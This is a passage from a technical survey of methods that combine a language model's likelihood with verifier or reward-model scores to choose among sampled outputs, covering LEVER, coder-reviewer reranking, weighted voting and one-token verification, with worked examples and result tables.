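Adding weights to the logarithms gives the general form

$$S(y) = a \log p(y \mid x) + b \log r(y),$$

with the plain product at $a = b = 1$. Some methods use the raw score in place of its logarithm. When a rule picks a single candidate, only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ matters. When it adds up $e^{S(y)}$ over candidates with the same answer, the size of the weights matters too, since larger weights let the best candidate dominate its group.

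Ostendorf, Kannan and colleagues fitted such weights for speech recognition in 1991, in *Integration of Diverse Recognition Methodologies Through Reevaluation of N-Best Sentence Hypotheses*. They took the 20 best transcriptions of each recording from one recogniser, rescored them with a second recogniser of a different design, and ranked them by a weighted sum of the two log scores, a grammar score, and the numbers of words and phonemes. The first recogniser got 75.7% of sentences right, the second 68.0%, and the combination 79.3%, but the team had fitted the weights on the same test set. In a second experiment, they used a simpler version of the second recogniser and tested the fitted weights on new recordings. The combination got 73.0% of sentences right, the same as the first recogniser alone.

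The theoretical argument for weights comes from machine translation. Systems around 2000 usually multiplied the probability of a translation by the probability of the source sentence given that translation, a product that follows from Bayes' rule. In *Discriminative Training and Maximum Entropy Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, Och and Ney (2002) pointed out that this product is guaranteed to be the best choice only if both factors are the true probabilities, which trained models approximate poorly. They replaced it with a weighted sum of logarithms and fitted the weights to example translations. On a German–English task about appointments and travel, fitting four weights raised the BLEU score (which measures overlap with human translations) from 43.9 to 49.7. The fitted weights ranged from 0.22 to 2.33, scaled so that their average was 1. The same argument applies directly to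 a likelihood and a verifier score, since neither is the true probability.

A parser assigns a grammatical structure to a sentence. To rerank a parser's candidates, Collins and Koo (2005), in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*, used the score

$$F(y) = a_0 L(y) + \sum_k a_k h_k(y),$$

where $L(y)$ is the original parser's log-probability and each of some 500,000 features $h_k$ is 1 if the structure contains a certain pattern and 0 otherwise. The features do the work of a verifier. Together with the log-probability they raised the parser's F-measure, a standard accuracy score, from 88.2% to 89.75%. Collins and Koo tried 10,000 values of $a_0$ before fitting the other weights, and found this step crucial compared with simply setting $a_0$ to 1.

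Neural translation systems kept the same form. *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2016) adds the log-probabilities of the translation given the source, the source given the translation, and the translation by itself, plus a term for length. *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation* (Yee, Ng and colleagues, 2019) reported gains of up to 3.2 BLEU points over the forward model alone. The system in *Facebook AI WMT21 News Translation Task Submission* (2021) set its weights by trying 1,000 random combinations on a validation set. Of these methods, the one in *A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking* (2022) is closest to a modern verifier. It fine-tunes a copy of the translation model to predict each candidate's evaluation score, then mixes the logarithm of that prediction with the candidate's length-normalised log-likelihood.

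*Improving Neural Parsing by Disentangling Model Combination and Reranking Effects* (2017) found that a weighted sum of two parsers' log-probabilities beat either one alone, whichever parser had supplied the candidates. The paper also examines whether searching with one model and scoring with another already combines the two. Best-of-N works this way, which complicates the comparison between using one signal and using two. Its formula contains no likelihood, but the generator determines which candidates the verifier scores.

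### LEVER

The best-known product with a trained verifier is LEVER, a method for turning plain-language requests into programs. As Ni, Iyer and colleagues (2023), in *LEVER*, describe it, the method has six steps:

1. The generator samples 50 database queries in the language SQL, or 100 Python programs.
2. The software removes exact duplicates.
3. It runs each remaining program and records the result or the error message.
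4. The verifier reads the request, the program and the result, and estimates the probability that the program is correct.
5. The software multiplies this probability by the program's likelihood.
6. It adds up the products of all programs with the same result, and returns a program that gives the result with the largest total.

With $E(y)$ for the result of running $y$, and $S$ for the set of distinct programs, the final score is

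$$R(y) = \sum_{y' \in S \,:\, E(y') = E(y)} p(y' \mid x)\, r(y').$$

The verifiers are small language models, about 0.5% of the generator's size. Their training labels come from running sampled programs and comparing the results with the correct results, so the training data need not include any correct programs. The table shows accuracy with OpenAI's Codex, an early model for writing code, as the generator. "Greedy" means generating a single program by choosing the most probable token at each step. The next column shows the accuracy from discarding programs that cause errors and then picking the most probable of the rest.

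| Benchmark | Task | Greedy | Likelihood, errors removed | LEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | SQL queries on databases | 75.3% | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| WikiTableQuestions | SQL queries on tables | 53.0% | 54.9% | 65.8% |
| GSM8K | Python for word problems | 67.2% | 72.6% | 84.5% |
| MBPP | Basic Python programs | 62.0% | 60.2% | 68.9% |

LEVER's gains over likelihood range from 4.6 to 11.9 points. It also beat voting where the paper compares them. On WikiTableQuestions, under the benchmark's official scoring, a majority vote among error-free programs scored 53.6% and LEVER scored 62.9%, while a perfect choice would have scored 74.6%. On GSM8K, earlier work had reached 78.0% with a majority vote over Codex's written solutions.

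These comparisons show that adding a verifier to the likelihood helps. None of the paper's tables or ablations gives the accuracy of choosing by verifier score alone, so they don't show whether the likelihood improves on the verifier. Ni and colleagues nevertheless conclude that mixing the two probabilities is better than relying on the verifier alone.

To compare how well each score sorts programs, Ni and colleagues ranked the sampled programs by verifier score, by likelihood and by the product of the two. They then removed a growing share from the bottom of each ranking and measured how many of the remaining programs were correct. The verifier score was better at ranking obvious mistakes low, but it sorted the top-ranked programs poorly on three of the four benchmarks, and the likelihood generally did better there. Ni and colleagues suggest that the top programs look so alike, and give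 such similar results, that a small verifier cannot distinguish them. The product sorted best on all four benchmarks, including GSM8K, where neither score alone separated the top programs well.

The plot is suggestive, but it seems to rank programs from all requests together. A high likelihood may then reflect an easy request, so the plot does not measure how well the scores separate correct from incorrect programs for the same request. A verifier-only row in the accuracy table would have shown directly whether including the likelihood improves selection.

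The ablations test other parts of the method. Without the execution result, the verifier lost 6.6 points on WikiTableQuestions, 5.6 on MBPP, 3.0 on Spider and 1.2 on GSM8K. Much of LEVER's advantage therefore comes from evidence the generator did not have when it wrote the program. Cutting the sample from 50 programs to 10 reduced performance by between 1.8 points (Spider) and 5.2 points (WikiTableQuestions).

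Adding up the scores of programs with equal results had mixed effects. With CodeGen, a weaker open-weight generator, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 18.3% to 22.1% but lowered it on Spider from 51.6% to 51.0%. Wrong SQL queries often return the same trivial result, such as zero or an empty table, and Ni and colleagues think the combined score of such a result can exceed that of the correct one.

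Multiplying by a verifier's score can also give lower accuracy than using likelihood alone. Ni and colleagues trained GSM8K verifiers on programs from two weaker generators, only 2.3% and 5.0% of which were correct, and then used them on Codex's programs. Accuracy was 70.0% and 71.9%, respectively, compared with 72.1% on the same questions when they discarded programs that produced errors and chose by likelihood. A verifier trained on Codex's own programs gave 83.7%.

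### Counting the likelihood twice

Step 2 of LEVER, removing duplicates, matters because products added up over sampled candidates have the same problem as votes weighted by likelihood. The likelihood counts twice, so the expected total for an answer is proportional to the sum of $p^2 r$ over its derivations instead of the sum of $p\,r$. Adding up the scores without the likelihood has the right target:

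$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \,:\, a_i = a} r(y_i)\Big] = \sum_{y \,:\, \text{answer}(y) = a} p(y \mid x)\, r(y).$$

In other words, adding up the verifier scores of sampled candidates already estimates the pooled product. No one needs to compute a likelihood.

Squaring $p$ can change which answer wins. In the eight-candidate example, the totals of $p^2 r$ are 0.0059 for A, 0.0089 for B and 0.0004 for C, so the wrong answer B overtakes A. Sampling at a low temperature increases the distortion. LEVER samples from Codex at a temperature of 0.6, which raises each token probability to the power $1/0.6 \approx 1.7$ before rescaling. If we ignore the rescaling, the expected total then weights each candidate by about $p^{2.7} r$.

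Removing duplicates corrects the double count only for outputs that repeat. With sampling from $p$ itself, a given text turns up at least once in $N$ draws with probability $1 - (1 - p)^N$, so the expected total over distinct candidates is

$$\sum_{y \,:\, \text{answer}(y) = a} \left[1 - (1 - p(y \mid x))^N\right] p(y \mid x)\, r(y).$$

For a short query with a probability of 0.1 and $N = 50$, the bracket is 0.995. The query almost certainly appears, and removing duplicates reduces its count from about five to one. For a long text with a probability of $10^{-6}$, the bracket is about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is $N$ times the probability, so the probability is squared again. Removing duplicates has practically no effect here because such a text almost never repeats.

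Both situations occur in LEVER. Only about 30% of Codex's sampled SQL queries were distinct, so removing duplicates changed the candidate set substantially. Of its Python programs, 90 to 94% were distinct. For Python, though, LEVER uses length-normalised likelihoods, which Ni and colleagues chose because they improved results. These likelihoods vary so little that the sum is close to a sum of verifier scores, which largely avoids the double count.

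CodeGen on Spider had neither protection, because about 94% of its queries were distinct and the method used their plain likelihoods. In this case, as in some others, adding up the products of candidates with the same result lowered accuracy. Double counting may have contributed, alongside the trivial results that Ni and colleagues blame. Picking the single candidate with the highest product avoids double counting because nothing is added up.

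### A reversed model in place of a verifier

The second factor need not come from a trained verifier. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, multiply a program's likelihood by the likelihood of the request given the program:

$$S(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x \mid y).$$

The first term is called the coder and the second the reviewer. The same language model computes both. For the reviewer term, the finished program is placed before the request in the prompt, and the model computes the probability of the request's words. The method therefore needs no training data, only one more pass of the model over each candidate. A length-normalised version divides each term by the length of the text it scores.

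The sum is a special case of an older objective that penalises outputs which are probable whatever the request. Take the log-likelihood minus a multiple of the output's general log-probability, and substitute $p(y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x)/p(x \mid y)$ from Bayes' rule:

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \alpha \log p(y) = (1 - \alpha)\log p(y \mid x) + \alpha \log p(x \mid y) - \alpha \log p(x).$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the choice. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the coder-reviewer sum up to a constant factor. The penalty lowers the score of candidates such as an empty function body, which has a high $p(y)$ because it could follow almost any request.

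The two sides of this equation would rank candidates identically if the model's probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule exactly, but they do not. Zhang and colleagues generally got worse results with the left side, for which they estimated $p(y)$ using a prompt that leaves out the request. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, the length-normalised versions scored 50.7% with the left side and 62.5% with the reviewer term. Computing the probability of the request after the program evidently captures information that the forward probabilities miss.

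To see which errors the product avoids, the experimenters added three useless programs to the samples for each problem. One contained only a return statement, one printed the numbers from 1 to 50 on separate lines, and one only repeated the request as a comment. Plain likelihood ranked the return-only program high, and length-normalised likelihood ranked the number-printing program high, in line with the length biases described earlier. The reversed likelihood ranked the copied request high, since a request is easy to predict from its own text. Each added program scored well on one signal but not the other, so the product ranked them lower. The main experiments filtered out most such programs before any ranking, so the remaining gains are harder to attribute to rejecting them.

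The main experiments covered six datasets and eight models, with 25 candidates per problem. The likelihood and product results, here and in the table, are for whichever version did better, with or without length normalisation. The product beat the likelihood in 43 of the 48 dataset-model combinations, by up to 17 points. Comparing the product with the reversed likelihood is a more demanding test of whether two signals beat one. The table gives the results for the strongest Codex model.

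| Dataset | Likelihood | Reversed likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting (Python charts) | 59.4 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 60.2 | 61.2 | 62.5 |
| MBPP, cleaned subset (Python) | 60.5 | 59.5 | 64.4 |
| MBPP (Python) | 60.7 | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| NL2Bash (shell commands) | 61.3 | 63.3 | 63.7 |
| Spider (SQL) | 74.1 | 67.5 | 74.5 |

Figures are percentages of correct programs, except for NL2Bash, which is scored by overlap with a reference command. The product beat the better single signal on five of the six datasets, but by less than half a point on two. Over all 48 combinations, it beat the best single signal in 36, tied in one and lost in 11, with a median difference of about 1.3 points. Eight of the 11 losses involved CodeGen models, and five were on the plotting dataset, where the likelihood was a much weaker signal than the verifier score.

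The product also has a practical advantage, which is that it doesn't require choosing between the two signals. The likelihood was the better single signal on Spider and the reverse likelihood was better on MBPP, so someone without an answer key may not know which to trust. The product was near the top on both. Tuning $\alpha$ usually improved results by less than a point over the default of 0.5.

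A trained verifier can do even better if its input includes new evidence. LEVER reached 81.9% on Spider with the same Codex model, although it used 50 samples instead of 25 and needed thousands of training examples.

### Fitted weights that can be negative

Statisticians call a weighted sum of log-probabilities from several sources a *logarithmic opinion pool*. The classical version requires weights that are at least zero and add up to one. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, drop both requirements in what they name a *sharpened logarithmic opinion pool*, or SLOP. With one generator and one verifier, it defines the distribution

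$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

A large $\alpha$ concentrates the choice on the generator's most probable outputs, and $\alpha = 0$ removes the generator's likelihood from the score. A negative $\beta$ favors candidates with lower verifier scores.

For long texts, the method draws candidates from the generator and then picks candidate $y_i$ with a probability proportional to

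$$\exp\big[(\alpha - 1)\log p(y_i \mid x) + \beta\, r(y_i)\big].$$

Subtracting 1 from $\alpha$ corrects for double counting. At $\alpha = 1$ the likelihood disappears from the formula, and the choice among the sampled candidates depends only on the verifier score. If the best $\alpha$ is below 1, the likelihood gets a negative weight, because sampling has already favoured probable candidates too strongly. A variant called hard selection takes the candidate with the highest value instead of choosing at random.

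The fitting procedure uses 200 questions with known answers. It starts with every weight at 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to raise the expected share of correct choices. The weights stay fixed after fitting.

The first experiment shows most clearly how the weights should depend on the verifier. It uses questions from ScienceQA, a multiple-choice benchmark with pictures. Each question has at most five answers, so the experimenters could compute the pool exactly instead of sampling it. The generator, LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored 63.4% with random sampling and 66.1% when it always gave its most probable answer. The experimenters used a synthetic verifier and varied its accuracy from 0 to 100%.

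With an accurate verifier, the fitted $\alpha$ was close to zero, as the objection to the product predicts. At moderate verifier accuracy, $\alpha$ was larger, and the pool generally did better than either signal alone. When the verifier's accuracy was below about 40%, roughly the accuracy of guessing on these questions, $\beta$ became negative. A verifier that picks the right answer less often than chance still carries information, since the answer it favours is probably wrong. When the experimenters did not allow a negative $\beta$, accuracy fell back to the generator's own level.

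A synthetic verifier is a favourable case, because its errors occur at a set rate and are probably largely unrelated to the generator's. A real verifier is likely to get some of the same questions wrong as the generator, so combining their scores can correct fewer errors. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino leave the effect of such correlations to future work.

Their second experiment used four small language models on GSM8K and no trained verifier. One model generated up to 200 candidates per question, and all four scored them by length-normalised log-likelihood. The table gives the fitted weights, with one row per generator.

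| Generator (accuracy of one sample) | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B (43.7%) | −0.04 | 2.55 | 10.2 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B (44.1%) | −9.44 | −2.36 | 1.94 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (63.6%) | −3.55 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (81.5%) | 4.65 | 6.81 | 6.12 | 8.82 |

In every row, Phi-3.5-mini, the most accurate model, gets the largest weight. The two weakest generators' own likelihoods get weights near or below zero, so their confidence adds little once a stronger model has scored the answer. The weights are large because length-normalised log-likelihoods differ so little. A difference of 0.04 times a weight of 34 changes the log score by about 1.4. For the same reason, subtracting 1 has almost no effect here. It would cancel the influence of sampling only if the scores were full log-likelihoods.

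A model can get a negative weight without preferring wrong answers. The four models' likelihoods tend to rise and fall together, because some texts are easy for any model to predict. Subtracting a weak model's likelihood from a strong one's can remove this shared part, much as the $-\alpha \log p(y)$ term above removes credit for generic programs. Such negative weights depend on the particular mix of models. In the table, Gemma's weight ranges from −9.44 to 4.65 depending on which model wrote the candidates.

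The fitted pool tended to beat best-of-N with either any one model's likelihood or the unweighted sum of all four. Its accuracy rose more steadily as the number of candidates grew, and hard selection improved it further. When Phi-3.5-mini was the generator, however, every method gained only slightly over a single sample, and all finished within a few points of one another.

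## Weighting each vote by a verifier's score

Because sampling already favours probable candidates, adding up their verifier scores estimates the pooled product without computing any likelihood. The resulting rule is a weighted vote, which Rakhsha and colleagues call weighted best-of-N and other papers call verifier voting. It has three steps:

1. Group the candidates by final answer.
2. Add up the verifier scores in each group.
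3. Return the answer with the largest total.

Write $n_a$ for the support of answer $a$ and $\bar r_a$ for the mean score of its candidates. Then

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i \,:\, a_i = a} r(y_i) = \arg\max_a \; n_a\, \bar r_a.$$

An answer's total is the number of votes it received times their mean score, so it combines evidence from the generator and the verifier. The rule reduces to majority vote if all scores are equal, and to best-of-N if every candidate has a different answer.

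The expected total is $N$ times the pooled product $\pi(a \mid x)\, \bar r(a)$. *Inference Scaling Laws* proves that, as $N$ grows, the accuracy of the weighted vote converges to the accuracy of choosing the answer with the largest pooled product. The expected difference between the two accuracies shrinks exponentially with $N$, so beyond some point improving accuracy requires a better generator or verifier.

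On some questions, this limit can be lower than majority vote's even when the verifier gives correct candidates higher scores on average, contrary to an informal claim in the paper. Suppose the correct answer A gets 40% of the candidates with a mean score of 0.70, B gets 35% with 0.90, and C gets 25% with 0.10. Wrong candidates average only 0.57, yet B wins the weighted vote by 0.315 to 0.280, while majority vote chooses A. If the correct answer's mean score is at least as high as that of each wrong answer, then in the limit the weighted vote gets right every question that majority vote does, and possibly others.

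### The eight candidates again

In the constructed example, the weighted vote returns the correct answer by a wide margin. The only change in the last column is that every B candidate has a score of 0.60.

| Final answer | Support | Mean score | Total | Total if B's scores are 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| B | 4 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| C | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

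With the new scores, the verifier still ranks every A candidate above every B candidate, but B wins because its extra vote outweighs its lower scores. The problem grows as one answer gets more candidates than the other. Ninety wrong candidates scored at only 0.10 each total 9.0, which beats the 8.5 total of ten correct candidates scored at 0.85 each.

*Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that in the worst case a weighted vote can fall short of the best answer by a fixed amount, even with an exact reward function and a very large sample. The theorem's condition compares the weights for rewards of 1 and ½, so it seems to concern answers that earn partial credit. If every wrong answer had exactly zero weight, a single correct candidate would win.

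### Early experiments on school mathematics

Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) proposed the weighted vote in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, as part of their DiVeRSe method. They sampled 100 candidates, 20 from each of five prompts, and trained a small language model as the verifier to estimate the probability that a candidate was correct. They needed only 1,000 training questions with known answers, and cutting that to 250 lowered accuracy by about two points. They compared all three rules on the same candidates for GSM8K, using three early OpenAI models as generators.

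| Generator | Majority vote | Best-of-100 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3% | 27.0% | 30.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3% | 62.7% | 68.9% |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0% | 65.9% | 82.3% |

In the last row, the verifier used alone (best-of-100) did 14 points worse than majority vote, but using its scores as weights improved the vote by 2.3 points. This is probably because one badly overrated candidate can decide best-of-100 but counts as at most one vote in a weighted vote. The weighted vote does not always beat best-of-100, though. On CLUTRR, which asks for family relationships in short stories, it matched best-of-100 with two generators and did slightly worse with the third. Best-of-100 scored 93 to 96% on this task, and majority vote scored 36 to 46%.

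Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) added a fourth step in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. After choosing the answer with the largest total, they returned the highest-scoring candidate that ended in it, so that the reader also got the best available explanation. With 96 candidates from a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter generator, majority vote got 22.3% of GSM8K problems wrong. The weighted vote got 14.8% wrong with an outcome scorer and 14.1% with a process reward model. Best-of-N was only about one point worse than the weighted vote, so most of the improvement over majority vote came from having a verifier at all.

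The effect on the reasoning was larger. Among solutions with correct final answers, human raters found mistakes in 11.4% of those chosen by majority vote, 4.4% of those chosen with the outcome scorer and 3.5% of those chosen with the process reward model. The fourth step probably explains part of the gap between majority vote and the verifiers, because majority vote returned a random candidate from the winning group. The raters also disagreed a good deal, so the small difference between the two verifiers is unreliable.

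A process reward model needs a label for every reasoning step, and human labels are expensive. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) produced the labels automatically. They had a language model complete the solution eight times from each step, and labelled the step good if any completion reached the correct answer. They then scored each of 256 candidates by its lowest step score.

| Generator | GSM8K: majority vote | GSM8K: best-of-256 | GSM8K: weighted vote | MATH-500: majority vote | MATH-500: best-of-256 | MATH-500: weighted vote |
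|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 88.0% | 93.2% | 92.4% | 39.4% | 44.5% | 45.2% |
| LLemma-34B | 82.6% | 90.9% | 89.7% | 44.2% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 88.2% | 93.3% | 92.5% | 45.4% | 47.0% | 48.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.9% | 87.1% | 86.3% | 35.1% | 37.3% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B after reinforcement learning | 87.4% | 88.4% | 89.1% | 42.3% | 41.1% | 43.5% |

Wang, Li and colleagues also tested an outcome scorer with each generator, which makes ten combinations per benchmark. On MATH-500, the weighted vote beat the better of the other two rules by 0.7 to 1.6 points in all ten. On GSM8K, it always beat majority vote but beat best-of-256 in only four. The margins are small, and the ten results on each benchmark come from the same problems, so they are not independent evidence.

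The paper's explanation is that voting can reduce accuracy when the verifier is strong enough for the task. The two Mistral rows support this. After reinforcement learning improved the generator, with the verifier unchanged, the weighted vote on GSM8K went from 0.8 points behind best-of-256 to 0.7 points ahead.

### One-Token Verification

Most verifiers are separate models that must read each candidate from the beginning. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OTV, which instead uses the intermediate results that a generator stores for every token as it writes. OTV adds one special token after the text so far. A small set of extra weights, active only for that token, computes a score between 0 and 1 from the stored results. Each score takes one pass over a single token, and scoring does not change what the generator writes.

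The training data are the generator's own candidates, labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. The target score for token $t$ of a candidate with $T$ tokens is

$$c_t = 0.5 + (z - 0.5)\,\frac{t}{T},$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for a wrong one. The target therefore starts at "undecided" and moves in a straight line to the final verdict. For the weighted vote, a candidate's score is the average over its last 100 tokens, and the vote ignores the lower-scoring half of the candidates.

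Zhuang and colleagues drew 128 candidates at a time from a pool of 256 per question and averaged the results over 64 runs.

| Generator | Questions | Majority vote | Best-of-128 with OTV | Weighted vote with OTV | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 75.4% | 73.4% | 83.3% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 66.5% | 53.9% | 69.3% | 83.1% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 66.7% | 63.2% | 70.8% | 83.8% |
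| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2025 | 41.8% | 47.1% | 49.6% | 68.8% |

The weighted vote beat both other rules in every row. The paper states that best-of-128 trailed weighted voting by more than 10 points on average, but the gap in its published figures averages 9.9 points over six scoring methods and 8.9 for OTV alone. The gap ranged from 23.7 points in favour of the weighted vote to 0.5 points against it.

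Discarding half of the candidates explains little of OTV's advantage, at least in the one case the paper reports in detail. With Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, a weighted vote over all 128 candidates scored 82.1%, 8.7 points above best-of-128.

Other verifiers helped much less as weights. AceMath-RM-7B, an outcome scorer, gave lower accuracy than majority vote in four of six combinations of generator and benchmark, by up to 7.8 points. Part of the loss may come from the filter, which removes correct candidates when the scores are poor. The comparison also favours OTV, because only OTV was trained on candidates from the same generator. A simpler version that used only the generator's final layer did consistently worse, which suggests that the stored results, or the extra weights that read them, matter.

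*Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) supports the same conclusion. With 64 candidates per question, it compared majority vote with votes weighted by a 7-billion-parameter process reward model and with votes weighted by a two-layer network that takes the generator's internal state as input. Across two generators and three benchmarks, weighting by the process reward model changed accuracy by −0.7 to +2.5 points relative to majority vote, while weighting by the small network raised it by 1.1 to 6.7 points.

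OTV can also score unfinished candidates, so a system can abandon weak ones early. Dropping the lower-scoring half every 300 tokens until one candidate remained cut the number of generated tokens by nearly 90%. But with only one answer left, there was no vote, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 67.0%, compared with 75.4% for a plain majority vote.

### Merging step scores

A process reward model's step scores must be reduced to one weight per candidate, and papers do this differently. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last step's score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the scores when they are probabilities and takes the minimum when they can be any real number. Multiplying would make little sense when scores can be negative, since two negative scores would give a positive product.

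The best choice depends on what the step scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Verifiers trained on labels like those of Wang, Li and colleagues instead predict whether the solution will eventually reach the right answer. Each score then already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying them would count the same doubt several times. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested this with best-of-8 in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The last score worked clearly better for verifiers trained on such labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on labels from humans or a judging model. The minimum was therefore probably not the best choice for the Math-Shepherd experiments.

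Weighting votes by the product of step scores also favors answers with shorter derivations. Five steps scored 0.9 each give a weight of 0.59, and ten give 0.35, so an answer reached in ten steps would need about 1.7 times as many votes to match one reached in five. The geometric mean is 0.9 in both cases. *Grounding the Score* (2026) found the geometric mean best or close to best among five ways of merging step scores, in best-of-8 tests on problems with images.

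Most of these comparisons used best-of-N, so they show only how well each method ranks candidates. *SCAN* (2025) used the minimum and the last score as vote weights, and found that voting beat picking the candidate with the highest minimum. Zhuang and colleagues give the clearest evidence on how much merging matters in a vote. When they merged OTV's scores over all tokens and kept every candidate, the maximum gave 75.8%, the mean 75.9% and the minimum 80.1%, compared with 75.4% for majority vote. Using only the last 100 tokens raised the three weighted results to 78.4%, 82.1% and 82.9%. With the same verifier and candidates, the gain over majority vote therefore ranged from 0.4 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on how the scores were merged.

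A strict process reward model also takes votes away from the correct answer when candidates reach it through faulty steps, even though their reasoning deserves low scores. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues checked candidates by hand and found many such cases, more so on harder problems.

### The scale of the scores

Adding 10 to every score, or squaring every score if all are positive, doesn't change which answer best-of-N chooses, but it can change the result of a weighted vote. Adding a constant $c$ to every score adds $c\,n_a$ to the total for answer $a$, which moves the result towards majority vote. In the original example, adding anything above 1.05 to each score would make B win.

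Negative scores cause a worse problem, because each candidate with a negative score lowers its answer's total. Outcome scorers trained only to rank candidates can produce such scores. One remedy is to convert each score $r$ to $1/(1+e^{-r})$, which is always positive but not necessarily a calibrated probability.

Raising positive scores to a power has the opposite effect to adding a constant. A power of 0 gives majority vote, and a very large power gives best-of-N. In the failure case above, where B's scores are 0.60, squaring the scores gives A 1.69, B 1.44 and C 0.90, so the correct answer wins again. Raising them to the fifth power instead puts C ahead of A, 0.77 to 0.73. Choosing a good power, like fitting any weight, requires questions with known answers.

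*Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) also avoids the dependence on scale, but does so by rescaling the answers' mean scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, doing the same for their vote counts, and averaging the two. In the failure case, this gives A 0.55 and both B and C 0.50, so A wins. However, the rescaling discards the size of the differences. With only two answers, every rescaled value is 0 or 1, so if one answer has more votes and the other has a higher mean score, they always tie, whether the votes are split 5 to 4 or 99 to 1.

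### Matching equivalent answers

Grouping by final answer requires testing whether two answers are the same. On GSM8K every answer is an integer, so comparing the text is enough. Uesato and colleagues note that this reliance on exact matches makes both majority and weighted voting less general than best-of-N.

If the software fails to recognize that two answers are equivalent, it splits their total score. Suppose the three A candidates in the original example end in "1/2", "0.5" and "50%". If the software treats these as different answers, their totals are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and B wins with 1.20. Correct answers with many equivalent forms, such as algebraic expressions, are especially likely to be split this way. Converting answers to a standard form before counting prevents most of these splits, and a computer algebra system can check whether two expressions are equal.

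Matching too loosely causes the opposite error. Rounding 0.333 and 0.335 to the same value would add a wrong answer's votes to those of a right one. Software can match programs by their results, but trivial results cause the same problem as with LEVER.

### Open-ended output

Essays, summaries and long explanations have no final answer to count. A graded measure of similarity can take the place of exact matching. Let $s(y, y')$ be 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for texts with nothing in common. The weighted vote then becomes

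$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} \sum_{j=1}^{N} r(y_j)\, s(y, y_j).$$

If $s$ is 1 for candidates with the same final answer and 0 otherwise, this is the ordinary weighted vote. If the verifier's scores are all equal, it is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older technique that Uesato and colleagues describe as related to majority vote but more general.

For example, suppose three summaries have scores of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, and each pair of them has a similarity of 0.8. A fourth has a score of 0.90 but a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. The first summary's total is $0.70 + 0.8 \times 1.25 + 0.1 \times 0.90 = 1.79$, and the fourth's is $0.90 + 0.1 \times 1.95 = 1.10$. The rule returns the first summary, while best-of-N would return the fourth.

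The results depend heavily on the similarity measure. Counting shared words takes little compute, but two summaries can share most of their words and differ on the one fact that matters. A language model can judge whether two texts mean the same thing, and Li and colleagues used this approach for single reasoning steps when they labelled training data. The compute required grows quickly with the number of candidates, since 128 candidates form 8,128 pairs. The rule also favours typical texts, so an unusually good essay may lose to several ordinary ones that resemble each other. When a task rewards originality, or when no similarity measure is reliable, best-of-N or a pairwise judge is safer.

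## Fitting the weights to a particular generator and verifier

In the raw weighted vote, a candidate scored 0.8 counts twice as much as one scored 0.4, and even a candidate scored 0.1 adds to its answer's total. There is no particular reason why these proportions should be right. In *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived the best weights under some simplifying assumptions. They then used questions with known answers to fit approximate weights to particular pairs of generator and verifier.

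### Deriving the best weights

Suppose the $N$ candidates for a question end in $m$ distinct answers, one of which is correct, and that before seeing any votes or scores we consider all $m$ equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the most probable answer is then the one that makes the votes and scores we see most likely. Calculating this likelihood requires three assumptions:

- On each try, the generator gives the correct answer with probability $q$ and each wrong answer with probability $(1-q)/(m-1)$.
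- Given the correct answer, the candidates are independent of one another.
- A candidate's verifier score $r_i$ depends only on whether the candidate is correct. Scores have density $f_1$ among correct candidates and $f_0$ among wrong ones.

If $a$ is the correct answer, every candidate ending in $a$ is correct and every other candidate is wrong. The log-likelihood is therefore

$$L(a) = \sum_{i \,:\, a_i = a} \big[\log q + \log f_1(r_i)\big] + \sum_{i \,:\, a_i \neq a} \Big[\log \frac{1-q}{m-1} + \log f_0(r_i)\Big].$$

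The sum over candidates that do not end in $a$ equals the sum over all candidates minus the sum over those that do:

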